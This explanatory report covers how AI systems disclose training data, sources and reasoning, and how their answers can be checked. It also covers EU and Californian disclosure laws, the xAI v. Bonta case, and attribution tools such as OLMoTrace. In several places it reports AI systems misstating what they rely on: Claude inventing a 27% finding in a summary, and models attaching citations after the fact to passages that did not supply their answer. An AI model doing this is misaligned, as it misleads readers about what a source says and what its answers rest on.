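# Knowledge Transparency and Semantic Verification: How AI Systems Disclose Sources and Reasoning, and How Their Answers Can Be Checked

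## What is disclosed, what is checked, and why they differ

Knowledge transparency and semantic verification are two ways to decide how far to rely on text written by an AI system. Neither term has a settled definition. In this report, knowledge transparency means that the system or its developer discloses what data went into training, which sources the system used for an answer, and how it reasoned. Semantic verification means that a person or a program checks whether the answer, as its reader would understand it, is true. The AI systems discussed here are language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

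### A figure that the paper did not contain

In April 2026, Sam Illingworth, a professor of critical AI literacy at Edinburgh Napier University, asked Anthropic's model Claude to summarise a research article he had written with Kirsten Jack. According to the summary, the article proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%, but the article contains no such figure (Illingworth, 2026, *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*).

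*Rhyme and reason*, published in 2018, describes poetry workshops that Illingworth and Jack ran with two community groups, one in Manchester for people with mental health needs and one in Bristol for refugees and people seeking asylum. They chose five of the resulting poems and interpreted them for what the writers knew and felt about environmental change. They did not study memory. They also accepted that readers might disagree with their interpretations, so "proved" misdescribes the work about as badly as the number does. The summary also misdated the article to 2019. Illingworth caught these errors only because he had co-written the paper.

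Somebody faced with the 27% could ask four separate questions:

- What did the developer train the model on, and did that include this article?
- Which source did the model use for this particular summary?
- How did the model get from that source, or from its training, to the figure?
- Is the statement true?

Disclosure addresses questions about training, sources and reasoning, but it does not settle whether an answer is true. Even if Anthropic confirmed that the article, which is free to read online, was in Claude's training data, the figure would still be false. Illingworth established that it was false without learning anything about how Claude had produced it. Claude may have had the article's text in its input and added something the text did not contain, or it may have composed a plausible summary out of its training, perhaps from little more than the title. Illingworth does not report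 which of these happened, and Claude's answer could have been the same either way.

The sentence also raises the questions of whether the article proved that poetry boosts memory by 27% and whether poetry boosts memory at all. Reading the article answers the first question, but the article contains no evidence on the second.

### How a language model produces text

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, give a plain account of the basic mechanism. A program splits text into tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks, and represents each token as a list of numbers called a vector. From the tokens so far, the model estimates a probability for every token that might come next:

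P(next token | all tokens in the input so far)

During training, the program compares the model's estimate of the next token with the token that came next in the text. It then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that govern its calculations, to make the correct token more probable in that context. Early large models trained this way on hundreds of billions of words. To write an answer, the model selects a token according to its estimated probabilities, adds it to the input and repeats the calculation.

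Training produces a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that reflect the training documents but include no index of them. A model that answers from its parameters alone therefore has no record of a source to consult. Developers usually train further on human ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which makes answers that people prefer more likely. Li, Yi and Chen (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, object that this gives a model no incentive to be factual. Their claim is too strong for current training in general, because some developers now also reward models for final answers that match a known correct one. But that reward does not require the model to name the right source.

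Retrieval means fetching documents while answering and placing them in the model's input, an arrangement usually called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In the formula above, it changes what is to the right of the bar. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) gave models five numbered passages of roughly 100 tokens for each question and instructed them to answer only from the passages and end every sentence with one citation, such as [2]. The model still computes each token with the same parameters, so its training and the passages can both shape the answer. It also generates the citation mark the same way as any other text. Other systems write the answer first and then search for documents that match it, so the citation cannot be a record of what the model used.

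Written reasoning, or chain of thought, is the working a model writes before its final answer. The model uses this text as input for everything it writes next, so the reasoning can influence the answer, but it doesn't have to. Researchers have tested how much the displayed steps affect the answer, and the effect varies considerably from task to task.

### Claim, support, truth and faithfulness

A claim is one statement in an answer that can be true or false on its own. Identifying it can require the earlier conversation. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) describe a conversation about the musician George Harrison in which the system answers "he was 25 years old". Nobody can check those words without the earlier questions, which show the claim is that Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. Some claims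 also need a date. For example, "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" is true now but was false in 2010.

A source supports a claim if a careful reader would conclude that the source states or implies it. This is close to Rashkin and colleagues' proposed test of whether an ordinary hearer would affirm the sentence "According to P, s", where P is the source and s is the claim. For example, three running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes support the claim that a film trilogy lasts 558 minutes, provided the reader knows which three films make up the trilogy and assumes that all the figures refer to the cinema versions. Careful readers can disagree about how much background knowledge to allow.

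A source can also support only part of a claim. Illingworth writes that he almost never sees invented references now when he uses these tools, but he does see overclaims, where the summary goes further than a real source does, for example by turning a correlation into a cause. He cites a 2025 comparison of 4,900 AI summaries with the original scientific texts. Most of the ten models generalised more broadly than the originals, although the Claude models stayed close to them.

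A statement is true if it matches how things are, whatever any source contains. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave truth out of their test and treat the quality of the source as a separate matter. Li and colleagues similarly distinguish truth from accuracy, since in practice "accuracy" often means agreement with a reference dataset, which can be wrong or out of date.

A citation can fail to support a true claim, or support a false one. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives a hypothetical example of the first case, in which an answer correctly names Berlin as the capital of Germany but cites a document about the city's nightlife that doesn't mention its being the capital. A reader who checked only whether the answer was correct would not notice the problem.

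In the opposite case, the source does state the claim, but the claim is false. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy*, reports that in February 2025 Google's AI Overview, the generated summary that appears with search results, cited an April Fool's article about microscopic bees powering computers and presented the story as fact. Checking only whether the source supports the claim would not catch this error. A careful reader of the article would see that it was a joke and so have a reason to distrust it as a source.

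Faithfulness is the degree to which a displayed source or line of reasoning influenced the answer. In the Berlin example, suppose the system had cited a document containing the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin". The citation would support the claim, but the model could have produced "Berlin" from its training and then attached the document because the words matched. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation. They point out that the output is identical whether or not the citation is faithful, so a reader cannot tell from the answer alone.

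Khan and Bhuyan show that a model can cite a passage that did not supply its answer. A small open model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, and cited a passage about Ledger. They then added four words of that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of a plot summary of a Batman television episode, and ran the model again. It gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the passage about Ledger was still in its input. The model had already given that answer without the four added words, so the plot summary cannot have supplied it. One example from a small model does not establish how often citations go wrong in this way.

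Researchers use different terms for these ideas. Some use "faithfulness" for what this report calls support, while Wallat and colleagues count a citation as faithful only if it both influenced the statement and supports it. This report uses the word for influence alone, so a faithful citation may not support the statement. "Hallucination", the common word for a model's errors, is even less precise. Li and colleagues use it for errors that include factual mistakes, made-up sources, real statements credited to the wrong source, and flattery.

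### Whether the model means anything by it

An older dispute concerns whether a program that has only ever processed text can mean anything by the text it produces. *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) compares such a program to a person trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where each entry leads only to other unknown strings of characters and never to the things they stand for. On this view, any meaning in the output is "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". Harnad had in mind programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, and he thought that connecting the symbols to sensory input might solve the problem.

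Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the argument to language models in 2020. They imagined two castaways on neighbouring islands who exchange messages by telegraph. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns without knowing any English, then cuts the cable and answers both people itself. The octopus has never encountered a coconut, and Bender and Koller argued that it could not work out from the signals alone what the castaways intended to communicate. They also predicted that it would fail when asked, for example, how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière observed in 2023 that language models often gave plausible replies to questions of this kind. Those replies count against the prediction, but the argument about meaning does not depend on it, because an octopus that answered every message well would still have had access only to signals.

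In their reply, Coelho Mollo and Millière separate five meanings of "grounding" and argue that the one at issue is reference, the relation by which the word "Paris" picks out the city. Linking words to sensory images does not establish reference by itself, because an image inside a system is another representation that needs a connection to the world. On their account, reference depends on the right history of causal relations to the world, so cameras and robot bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient. They think that some language models have this history, particularly those that developers have trained further with human feedback, but they expressly do not claim that these models understand language. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) objects that it is unclear what successful reference achieves if it is not evidence of understanding. The matter remains open,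 and *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) still presents text as ungrounded in Harnad's sense.

We can check a claim without resolving this dispute. Suppose the octopus sends the castaway a message that there is fresh water on the north side of the island. She reads English, so the message has a definite meaning for her, and she can walk over and look. If Harnad is right, that meaning comes entirely from her head, but it is still the meaning she will act on and needs to test. The definition of support likewise refers to what a hearer would affirm and doesn't mention the speaker's mind. The dispute matters more for displayed reasoning, which readers may be tempted to treat as a report of the model's thoughts.

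### Who can see what

Users, outside auditors and developers have unequal access to the evidence. A user sees what the product displays. An outside auditor, such as a university group or a firm hired by the developer, can run systematic tests and may have further access by agreement. Some records stay with the developer unless it chooses or is legally required to release them.

| | Training data | Sources used for an answer | How the model reached the answer | Truth of a claim |
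|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Any summary that the developer publishes, in some places because the law requires one | Citations and links on the screen | The displayed reasoning, which may be a shortened version | Can check against outside evidence |
| Outside auditor | The same, plus samples or records if the developer grants them | Effects of changing the input; search logs if the developer grants them | Effects of changing the input; internal calculations if the parameters are public | Can check against outside evidence |
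| Developer | The full collection, as far as it kept records | Full logs of searches and retrieved passages | The full reasoning text and all internal calculations | Can check against outside evidence |

What can be checked depends on the product. Khan and Bhuyan used models with public parameters and free, publicly available computing time, so they could hold the five passages fixed, change four words and compare the results. A person using a commercial chatbot seldom controls which passages the system retrieves and cannot easily repeat that test. However, publishing a model's parameters does not disclose its training data. Shao notes that limited information about what data developers use, and how the data shape a model, makes it difficult to audit why a model produces a given output.

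Even full access to a system does not fully explain its answers. The developer can look up which passages the system retrieved, but a log of the input does not establish which part of the input influenced the answer. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a large trained network as a black box in this sense, with no explicit rules inside it that anyone could read.

The column on truth is the same for everyone. A "made by AI" label identifies where a text came from but doesn't show whether its claims are true. The developer's private records would not have helped much with the 27% either. Illingworth needed a copy of the article, and any reader who opened it could have made the same check.

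## Public summaries of training data

Two laws now require AI developers to publish a summary of the data used to train their models. Article 53(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2025, and California's AB 2013 has applied since 1 January 2026. Neither law requires developers to release the data itself.

### What the EU template covers

Article 53(1)(d) applies to providers of general-purpose AI models, including open-source models and those behind the well-known chatbots. Providers must fill in the form annexed to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). They have until 2 August 2027 to do so for models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025.

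The Commission designed the form mainly for people with rights to protect, such as authors whose books may be in the data or people whose personal details may be. It also expects the summaries to help researchers and companies that build on a model. It does not list checking particular answers among the purposes.

| Part of the template | What the developer must state | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
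| Provider and model (1.1–1.2) | Names, contact details, date of release in the EU, any earlier model it modified | |
| Data as a whole (1.3) | Types of media, size within one of three ranges, kinds of content, latest collection date, languages | Exact size, share of each source |
| Public datasets (2.1) | Name and link for each large dataset, general description of the others | The documents it kept after filtering |
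| Licensed data (2.2.1) | Whether it has commercial licences, and for which media | Names of licensors and works |
| Other private datasets (2.2.2) | Names if the public already knows them, otherwise a general description | All other names |
| Web pages it crawled (2.3) | Names and behaviour of its crawlers, dates, kinds of site, the domains that supplied the most content | Smaller domains, individual pages |
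| User data (2.4) | Whether it trained on conversations with its models or on data from its other products, and which products | Amounts |
| Synthetic data (2.5) | Whether it trained on the output of other AI models, and which ones | Amounts |
| Other sources (2.6) | A narrative description, for example of scanned books or data that people labelled | Names and amounts |
| Processing (3) | How it respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content | Details of its methods |

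Several of these fields depend on thresholds. A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all public data of that media type. For crawled pages, the developer must list the top 10% of domains by amount of content, while a small company may list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The size ranges are wide. For text, they are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion, so the amount of training text for two models in the middle range can differ by a factor of up to 10,000.

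In January 2025 the AI Office (2025), the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, presented a draft template with separate sizes for licensed, privately acquired and crawled data. The final template has only a total for each media type, and the Commission states that developers need not disclose the exact mix. Readers therefore can't tell whether a model was trained mostly on newspapers or mostly on forum posts.

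The mandatory fields also leave out documents that a system retrieves while answering, because Article 53(1)(d) mentions only training. The Commission accepts that these documents may significantly influence the output and invites developers to describe them voluntarily. Developers also do not have to identify individual works, which in the Commission's view would go beyond a "summary". The Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped a particular domain.

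The template has another gap, which involves Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It classes Common Crawl's snapshots as public datasets, and its list of domains covers only pages that the developer crawled itself or had someone crawl for it. A developer that takes all its web text from Common Crawl can therefore name the archive and list no domains.

### California's twelve topics

AB 2013 has no template. The developer must post a "high-level summary" on its own website that covers at least twelve topics, which Reason's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces from a court decision:

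1. the sources or owners of the datasets;
2. how the datasets serve the purpose of the system;
3. the number of data points, for which a general range is enough;
4. the types of data points;
5. whether the datasets include material under copyright, trademark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain;
6. whether the developer bought or licensed them;
7. whether they include personal information;
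8. whether they include aggregate consumer information;
9. whether and why the developer cleaned or modified them;
10. when the collection took place, and whether it continues;
11. when the developer first used them;
12. whether it used synthetic data.

The law covers generative AI systems released to Californians since the start of 2022, including free ones, and has no exemption for small companies. In some respects it goes further than the EU template, which doesn't require developers to state directly whether the data include copyrighted works. But because "high-level" has no fixed meaning, developers can answer in very general terms. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes how OpenAI's disclosure groups the data for all its systems into broad sources: public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers,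 and synthetic data. OpenAI adds that it began collecting data around 2018. Because the disclosure covers all the systems together, readers learn almost nothing about any particular model.

### One summary and one answer

The Swiss AI Initiative (2026) published a summary of the training data for version 1.5 of its open language model, Apertus. This summary is a favourable example because independent evaluators had recommended the one for the first Apertus models as a pattern for other developers to follow.

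The Swiss AI Initiative ticks "more than 10 trillion tokens" in the field for text and volunteers the actual figure, 17 trillion. It describes the content as public datasets drawn mainly from web documents in over 1,000 languages. It says it filtered the data to comply with robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner tells crawlers which pages not to visit, and removed personal information where applicable. It also describes the training data as fully transparent and reproducible.

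Suppose that Apertus, working without retrieval, had produced the false 27% in the summary of Illingworth's article. A reader would learn from the public summary of its training data that the model trained mostly on public web text. The article is free to read online, so it could well be in that data. If the publisher's robots.txt file barred crawlers, the reader would have reason to expect that the filter had removed the article, although copies on other sites might remain.

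The summary can't settle the matter, and no summary of readable length could. If the article runs to 10,000 tokens, it would make up less than a billionth of the collection. The developer of Apertus chose to use open data, so anyone with enough storage and skill can search the datasets. Nobody outside Anthropic can search the full collection for Claude, the model that produced the 27% figure. Even if a search found the article, it wouldn't show whether the model had drawn on it for the figure.

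Other fields are more helpful for judging an answer. If a model describes an event that took place after the latest collection date, no training document could have reported the event, so the system must have retrieved the description, inferred it or made it up. The languages and subjects listed can indicate where a model is likely to be weak or strong. SpeakLeash, a Polish open collaboration, used an optional field in the summary for its Bielik model to describe data from Polish and EU law and administration, as well as Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian. Knowing that the training data included Polish law would be useful to a Polish lawyer, though it doesn't establish that any given answer about Polish law is right.

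### How the published summaries score

The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin searches for EU summaries and grades them using the method described in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). The method uses 242 questions about the individual pieces of information in the template. Each question is worth 0, 0.5 or 1, and those the researchers considered more important have greater weight. A transparency score combines clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness. A usefulness score combines how easy the document is to find and use with how well its intended readers can understand it. One evaluator scores each summary and another verifies the result.

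By 2 December 2026, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, the Lab had found 80 summaries and graded 64 of them. Counting the grades on that page gives this distribution:

| Grade, including plus grades | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 7 |
| B | 9 | 4 |
| C | 46 | 26 |
| D | 3 | 26 |
| F | 0 | 1 |

Most of the best grades went to small or open projects, such as Pleias, Apertus and OpenLLM France. Every graded OpenAI summary, including the one for GPT-6 Astra, received C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness. Anthropic's received C or C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, Meta's received C and D+, and Google's received C+ and C. The Lab also lists 46 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, that in its preliminary view need a summary but for which it could not find one.

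Some of those 46 may not need a summary. Under the Commission's rules, a developer can cover several models with one summary if the content is identical, and outsiders often can't tell how two models are related. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), a post of 7 August, gives the example of OpenAI, which had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for Sol. The Lab reasons that if Sol derives from Luna, OpenAI might not owe a separate summary unless the differences are significant.

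The same post lists the faults behind the low grades. No provider had listed the websites it crawled. Most named Common Crawl as a source without giving the version. Each version covers a different period, so a reader needs to know which one was used to look up the pages it included. Mistral had not named its crawlers, so website owners can't block them. Anthropic wrote that "some data" was collected up to a certain date, and Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a given measure to filter out illegal content, so a reader can't tell what either company did for the model in question. Google used one document for a whole family of models. The documents were also hard to find, and the Lab found several only by accident.

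The complaint about missing domains isn't always fair, because a developer that relied on Common Crawl alone would have none to list. Companies that run their own crawlers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, can't use that defence.

A grade measures how well a developer filled in the form, not how much the public learns. The template requires very little about licensed data, which is all Bria AI says it used for training, and the company's short answers earned B+ for transparency and A+ for usefulness. Blankvoort and colleagues score the optional fields as if they were mandatory, to reward developers who volunteer more, so a company can comply with the law and still get a mediocre grade. The evaluators also cannot compare the published documents with the training data, so a summary with an A could contain false statements.

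Another measure, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, scores developers on what they disclose about their models, including training data. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the researchers changed the indicators between those editions, so the drop alone does not show that developers disclosed less. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that the index allows comparison between companies, but that it is unclear what each indicator is supposed to achieve, for instance whether it would protect privacy or copyright.

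### Does disclosure serve its stated goals?

That objection belongs to a wider argument. Shen and colleagues, a group at Stanford University, think that laws on data transparency fail in three ways. The required information does not match the goal (a specification gap), nobody makes sure that developers provide it accurately (an enforcement gap), and accurate information may still change nothing (an impact gap). To explain the mismatch with goals, they distinguish five levels of disclosure:

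- **1a, dataset information:** what the data contain and how the developer processed them.
- **1b, supply chain:** who collected, licensed or labelled the data, and on what terms.
- **2a, membership access:** a yes or no answer to whether a given document is in the data.
- **2b, subset access:** samples or parts of the data.
- **2c, full access:** all the data.

The minimum level of disclosure needed depends on the goal. A level 1a statement, if true, is enough for a customer who wants to avoid products trained on personal data. An author who wants to know whether a model was trained on her book needs 2a, and an auditor who wants to test whether the data represent a population needs 2b or 2c.

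The EU and Californian rules stay at level 1, although the AI Act's stated aim is to help people enforce their rights. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission expects only that rightsholders will be better able to assess which types of content a developer used and how far the developer met the conditions for lawful text and data mining. If an illustrator suspects that Grok trained on one of her drawings, the Californian summary may, according to Popular AI, give her a dataset source and a collection period to investigate, but it provides no searchable list of works. On this point, the evidence supports Shen and colleagues.

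The levels are less separate than their scheme suggests, though. The name and version of a Common Crawl snapshot are level 1a information, but anyone can use them to check whether the snapshot contains a given page. Disclosing a public dataset's exact name and version therefore comes close to giving membership access, although the developer may have filtered the page out afterwards. This makes the missing version numbers a more serious fault than they may seem, and developers could add them without revealing any private documents.

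Shen and colleagues compare enforcement of training data summaries to enforcement of American food labels, which advocates of AI transparency often hold up as a model. In random samples from 1994, the Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. Both federal agencies responsible for food labels later stopped random checks, and between 1998 and 2008 the Food and Drug Administration obtained only two court injunctions against misleading labels. Shen and colleagues argue that if regulators with large scientific staffs can't verify vitamin content, agencies with few AI experts are unlikely to verify trillions of tokens of training data.

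They consider California's law the weaker of the two. It doesn't assign enforcement to any agency, so cases would have to go through the state's Unfair Competition Law, which carries civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. In the EU, fines for violating Article 53(1)(d) can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers also have a reason to disclose little, because honest disclosure can expose them to copyright or privacy suits that cost far more than a Californian penalty.

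The timing of the EU summaries fits the view that penalties matter. In January 2026, more than five months after the duty began, Blankvoort and colleagues found no summary from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Google and OpenAI told the news outlet Euractiv that they were still working to understand the requirements. The Commission could impose fines from 2 August. The Lab had found 39 summaries by 7 August and 80 by December, when all six companies had published at least one. New models explain part of the increase, and a longer search will also have found more documents.

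California's experience partly contradicts the prediction, since low penalties have so far not led the large developers to ignore the law. OpenAI and Anthropic posted their disclosures there without going to court, as Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* points out, and the state's Justice Department has requested money to monitor compliance. However, OpenAI's summary is so general that publishing it carried little risk.

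The European Commission says the EU's AI Office prefers to start with informal talks, which it calls "technical compliance dialogues". The office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. On 1 September the Commission confirmed that the requests had gone to more than thirty companies and concerned both safety and copyright, but it did not name the companies, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

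Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the copyright requests went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary nor taken part in the informal talks, and required them to supply one and explain how they comply with copyright law. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) instead links the thirty-odd companies to safety and security measures, so it is unclear how many companies received which questions. In October the Commission was still reviewing the replies. Such a request precedes any formal proceedings and does not mean that a company has broken the law.

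These steps can make companies publish summaries, but it is harder to ensure that the summaries are accurate. The AI Office may verify that a developer has filled in the template correctly, but the Commission has said that it will not check whether specific works were in the data. Outsiders can only run technical tests on the finished model, which cannot confirm general statements such as "we removed personal information". The office may also have too few people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain, which judged the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

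Evidence is most limited on the impact of disclosure. Shen and colleagues argue that disclosure will change what developers do only if the audience understands it, customers have an alternative to switch to, and the resulting pressure pushes companies towards better practice. They doubt that any of these conditions holds for language models. Developers train most large models on as much of the web as they can get, so a customer who objects may have no alternative. Companies may also respond in unwanted ways. When an American law required food producers to declare sesame, more products listed it as an ingredient, because producers risked little by over-reporting. An AI developer could similarly state that its data "may include" copyrighted works and personal information, which would be safe for the developer but uninformative to readers.

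Few ordinary users are likely to study such documents, so Shen and colleagues argue that the law should support journalists, academics and non-profit groups who can interpret them. The AI Accountability Lab already does this. It discussed its criticisms with the Apertus team, who accepted them and promised to take them into account in their next summary. The summary for version 1.5 nevertheless received a lower grade for transparency than the original, B+ instead of A. No developer is yet known to have changed its training data because of a summary.

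### Trade secrets and compelled speech

Developers also object to these laws because the choice and mix of training data helps distinguish competing models, and revealing their sources may help rivals. The Commission accepted this in part, so the template requires little about licensed and private data. xAI, the developer of Grok, has asked the courts to block California's AB 2013 in *xAI v. Bonta*.

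xAI has three main arguments. It says that the state is forcing it to speak about how it builds Grok, contrary to the First Amendment, and that the court should apply strict scrutiny. Under that test California would have to prove that the law serves a compelling interest and is closely fitted to it. xAI also considers the law too vague to follow. Finally, it argues that the forced publication of trade secrets takes its property without compensation. The age of some of the systems strengthens this last point, as developers who released a product in 2022 had no warning that they would later have to describe its data.

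California replies that the summaries are factual product information, like other consumer disclosures, and that a less demanding test applies. On 4 March 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal denied a preliminary injunction. He found that the law probably regulates commercial speech, because it gives the public information for deciding whether to use a model, or rely on its output, over its competitors. xAI had alleged that the law indirectly attempts to influence Grok's opinions, but the judge found nothing in its text to suggest this.

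He accepted that training datasets could in principle be trade secrets, but found xAI's submission too "generalized" and "abstract" because it did not show that xAI's datasets differ from competitors' in a way that deserves protection. Mondaq adds that xAI's case is harder to make because OpenAI and Anthropic complied easily. xAI has since published a California disclosure, which names broad groups of sources, and EU summaries for at least two Grok models.

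The decision settled only whether xAI should get temporary relief. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states (No. 26-1591), and called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, 2026, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*). In a later brief, it argued that rivals could learn which data to collect from even a partial account of its sources. The Knight Institute at Columbia University, which litigates on free speech, filed a brief supporting California. It argued that laws promoting accurate information about commercial products deserve a relaxed standard of review, and that this one does not appear to burden xAI's speech unduly (Knight Institute, 2026, *xAI v. Bonta*).

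The judges seemed sceptical of xAI at the hearing on 18 November and cited recent Ninth Circuit decisions in favour of disclosure laws on drug prices and climate, according to Atkins (2026) in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. However, Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reports that the court temporarily blocked the rules on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, though it let California demand figures for a company's own emissions and purchased energy. A court could likewise uphold AB 2013's disclosure requirements on only some of its twelve topics.

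California's lawyers stress that the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified a single trade secret it would have to publish. More general summaries make that defence stronger, but readers learn less from them. Requiring the names and versions of datasets would make the summaries much more useful, but it would also strengthen xAI's case. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had published no decision by 28 November, and the duty to disclose remains in force while it deliberates.

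## Tracing an answer to training data

Training data attribution is the attempt to connect a sentence of an answer with particular training documents. A public summary can't do this because it describes the collection as a whole. A program can search the training data for the answer's wording, or use the model's parameters to estimate which documents influenced the answer. Both methods require access to the data, so researchers mostly test them on models whose training data is public.

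### Matching text word for word

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, publishes its OLMo models together with all their training data. Its tool *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) highlights the parts of an OLMo answer that occur word for word in that data. For the model OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, from every stage of training.

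Reading all of that for each answer would take far too long, so the developers built an index in advance. For every position in the data, they took the text from that point onwards, and they sorted all these texts as a dictionary sorts words. Every occurrence of a phrase is then in one place, and a search that halves the remaining range each time finds it in about 40 steps. If the phrase doesn't occur, the search ends where it would have been, and one of the two neighbouring entries has the longest possible beginning in common with it. The tool then works in five steps:

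1. **Find the matches.** For each token of the answer, it looks up the longest span starting there that occurs in the data. It drops spans that lie inside longer ones, and it doesn't let a span continue past the end of a sentence.
2. **Keep the rare ones.** It multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each span and keeps the spans with the lowest products. The number it keeps is 5% of the number of tokens in the answer, rounded up.
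3. **Retrieve documents.** It fetches up to ten documents for each span, chosen at random if there are more.
4. **Merge.** It joins overlapping spans into one highlight, and passages from the same document into one entry.
5. **Rank and display.** It orders the documents by BM25, a standard search formula that scores a document by the query words it contains and gives rare words more weight. Here the query is the user's question plus the answer. Colours indicate high, medium or low relevance, and the user can open each document to read more of the context.

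Take the sentence "The study proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%", a version of the false claim about Illingworth's article. Suppose each word is one token and the training data consists of three invented sentences. The word frequencies are also invented, such as 1 in 20 for "the" and 1 in 100,000 for "boosts".

| Longest match | Document that contains it | Product of frequencies |
|---|---|---|
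| The study proved that | "The study proved that sleep matters." | 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| that poetry boosts | "She said that poetry boosts morale." | 2 × 10⁻¹² |
| boosts memory by 27% | "Our app boosts memory by 27% in a week." | 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ |

If this sentence were the whole answer, the tool would keep only one span, "boosts memory by 27%", because 5% of nine tokens rounds up to one. In a 60-token answer, it would keep three. If it kept the three spans from this sentence, it would merge them because they overlap at "that" and "boosts". The user would then see the entire false sentence highlighted as a match, although no document contains it.

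*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) presents SimpleTrace, a version of the method that corrects this fault by merging overlapping spans only if the combined text also occurs in the data. In the example, it would leave three separate matches, and the reader could see that no document connects poetry with the 27%. The fault affects the display, not the search. In the paper's tests, SimpleTrace and a reconstruction of OLMoTrace both found the correct longest match at all 19,080 positions.

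OLMoTrace is fast enough to use during a conversation. Finding the spans and retrieving the documents took an average of 4.46 seconds on 98 conversations with answers averaging 458 tokens. Liu and colleagues also used OpenAI's GPT-4o to score whether the documents were on topic, on a scale from 0 to 3, after finding that its scores mostly agreed with those of a human expert (a correlation of 0.73). The top document scored 1.82 on average and the top five scored 1.50. About 63% of the top documents scored 2 or 3, and the rest were too general or off topic. The scale doesn't measure whether a document supports the answer or influenced it, and Liu and colleagues warn users not to assume either.

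Short matches are weak evidence that the model copied anything. Barmina and colleagues found that sentences absent from the training data still shared spans of 6.5 to 8 tokens with it on average, and 49 at most, so they counted only spans of at least 50 tokens as long matches. When they gave three open models everyday sentences to continue, fewer than 1% of the outputs contained a long match. The share was 9% to 14% when the prompt was the opening of a training document. With no prompt, OLMo 3 32B produced a long match in 41% of its outputs, mostly coding exercises and other code. The models had no chat training, so the rates for chatbots may differ. If chatbots behave similarly, word-for-word matching can link only a small part of ordinary answers to a copied source. It also misses paraphrases.

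The method also takes a lot of storage and computing time to set up. The index for OLMo 3's training data takes up 52 terabytes, and Barmina and colleagues needed 60,000 to 70,000 processor hours to build it.

### Estimating influence

A document can influence an answer without having any wording in common with it. The direct way to find out would be to remove the document, train the model again and compare the answers, but nobody can afford a training run for each of several billion documents. Influence functions estimate the result from a single trained model. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, write the estimate as:

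I(z, z′) = ∇L(θ\*, z′)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(θ\*, z)

- **z** is a training text, **z′** is the answer, and **θ\*** stands for the trained model's parameters.
- **L** is the loss, which is higher the less probable the model finds a text.
- **∇L(θ\*, z′)** is the gradient for the answer. It has one number per parameter, which tells how fast the loss on the answer would rise if that parameter increased slightly.
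- **∇L(θ\*, z)** is the gradient for the training text.
- **H**, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average loss over all the training data curves as the parameters change. Multiplying by its inverse, **H⁻¹**, gives less weight to changes that the rest of the data would resist.

The result is a single number. If it is positive, removing the training text should make the answer less probable.

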